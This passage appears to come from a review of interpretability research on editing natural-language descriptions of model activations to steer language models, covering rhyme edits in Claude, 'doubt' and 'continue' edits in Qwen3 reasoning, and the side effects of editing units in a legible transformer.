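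Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended with "rabbit". The description from the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. When they applied the edit strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, including one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

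### The "doubt" and "continue" edits

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used the same method to change how a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, works through maths problems. The model often stops to check its work in a paragraph that begins "Wait". The verbalizer's descriptions usually end with a prediction of the text that comes next, and Vitenko replaced that prediction with one of two fixed passages. In the "doubt" passage, the predicted sentence is one such as "Wait, let me double-check that", and in the "continue" passage, it is one that continues the calculation.

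The test used 200 chains of thought that had reached the right answer. In each, Vitenko picked two paragraph endings, one after which the model had continued normally and one just before a "Wait". Vitenko then added an edit once, at low strength, and had the model write 60 more tokens. The table shows how often the next paragraph opened with an expression of doubt.

| Position | No edit | Random vector of the same length | "Doubt" edit | "Continue" edit |
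|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 35.1% | 6.5% |
| Before a "Wait" paragraph | 96.5% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 74.2% |

The random vector, the most important control, had little effect in either place, so the edits didn't work merely by disturbing the model. Each edit also moved the rate in the direction its text suggests, and only where the rate could still move that way. Doubt was already almost certain before a "Wait", so the "doubt" edit couldn't add much there.

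Even so, a user who expected any single result to match the edit's label would usually be wrong. After the "doubt" edit, the model still carried on without doubt about 65% of the time. After the "continue" edit, it still expressed doubt 74% of the time. The best guess about the next paragraph is therefore the same with or without the edit, even though the edits passed a test of average effect.

The measure of doubt is also crude. It is based on whether a paragraph's first sentence contains any of 13 English words and phrases, including "But". It would miss a check whose first sentence contains none of them, and could count an ordinary "But" as doubt. Vitenko deliberately used low strength, because at higher strengths even the control edits reduced doubt and the result no longer depended on the text's content.

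Vitenko then averaged the "continue" edit over 35 places in one chain of thought and added the resulting direction at paragraph breaks while the model solved new problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this cut tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. Random vectors didn't shorten the answers. Asking the model to be concise cut tokens by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy, so the edit had limited practical value on easy problems.

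On competition problems, the same direction failed the stability requirement. Accuracy fell from 50% to 43%, and the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. A reader would not expect this from the phrase "continue the derivation". The push may have lowered accuracy partly by removing checks that the model needed, but the tests don't separate this from its other effects.

Averaging the "doubt" edit in the same way produced a direction with no measurable effect on doubt, possibly because all 35 places came just before a doubtful paragraph, where the edit had little left to add. Reversing the "continue" direction did add doubt. At a quarter of full strength, it raised the average number of doubtful paragraphs per answer from 28.7 to 53.2.

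Five paraphrases of the "continue" passage gave noticeably different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.754, where 1 means identical. A user who rewrote a description in their own words might therefore get a different edit from the one the researchers tested.

Vitenko also didn't test whether the descriptions were necessary. The reconstructor might produce an equally good direction from two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing. In that case, the experiment would show that text can steer the model, but not that editing a description of its state adds anything. The autoencoder was also less accurate on reasoning, where it accounted for only 30% of the variation in activations, compared with 63% on web and chat text.

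### Better descriptions and better controls

Reducing the false claims in a description may not make it a better control. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. The descriptions became more accurate about the text, but slightly worse at naming a concept that the researchers had secretly added to the activations. When they used the same reward for longer, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

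They also tested whether the descriptions could be used to detect when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. To label each case, they removed the hint and checked whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed. Their improvements to the autoencoder helped on most of their other tests but not on this one, and training beyond the first 100 rounds didn't help either. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about how the model would respond to a different prompt. That would fit the finding that activation-reading tools didn't improve forecasts of the effects of prompt edits. They didn't test editing the descriptions.

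In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) studied a model designed to be readable from the start. Many of its internal units combine two detectors, *A* and *B*, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Some units compute *A* × *B*, which is high only when both detectors are on, and others compute *A* × (1 − *B*), which is high only when *A* is on and *B* is off. Training pushes the detectors' values towards 0 or 1, but penalizes detectors that stay the same whatever the input.

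Oskin edited a unit by changing what it adds to the model's calculation when it is active. If the unit's activity at a given token is *a*, the edit adds

$$a\,\beta\,E_T$$

where $E_T$ is the vector for a word such as "France" and β is the strength. Oskin adjusted β so that each edit promoted its word by the same amount where the unit was active, then measured how much the model's predictions changed where it was inactive. These two measurements correspond closely to matching effect and stability.

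The formula makes one result easy to understand. If *a* is close to 0 almost everywhere, the edit adds almost nothing in most places. Units that switched clearly between on and off had a median side effect about 370 times smaller than units that spent most of their time in between. (The comparison partly reflects position in the network, because the worst units were mostly in the first layer.)

Oskin checked whether the output of each unit corresponded to a recognizable word or category. Units with such outputs tended to have larger side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.48, so someone who chose the units with the clearest names would tend to choose worse places to edit. How selectively a unit switched on mattered, rather than how readable its name was.

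A clear label on a unit also didn't guarantee that the model depended on that unit. Switching off any one of the *A* × *B* units usually made almost no difference to the model's predictions, although switching off all of them together made the predictions much worse. In the early layers, many units had the same function, so the others could compensate for the missing one. In later layers, the model spread a single concept across many units.

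Even when an edit affects the output, a one-word label can leave the edit's effect unclear. Adding the vector for the word "France" late in the model made that word more likely, but the other predictions no longer resembled those of a model that had read about France. A different vector, calculated from the model's activations on texts with and without France, produced more natural predictions, including "Paris" and "French". Either edit could be labeled "France", so a user couldn't tell from the label whether the edit promotes the word or makes the model continue as though France had come up.

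Oskin's results come from one training run of a model with 125 million parameters, far smaller than a modern chatbot, and no users took part. Oskin measured side effects only at positions where a unit was inactive. Across all positions, edits to the readable model changed its predictions nearly as much as edits to a conventional one (0.019 against 0.026 on the same scale), though the readable units made it easier to predict where the changes would occur.
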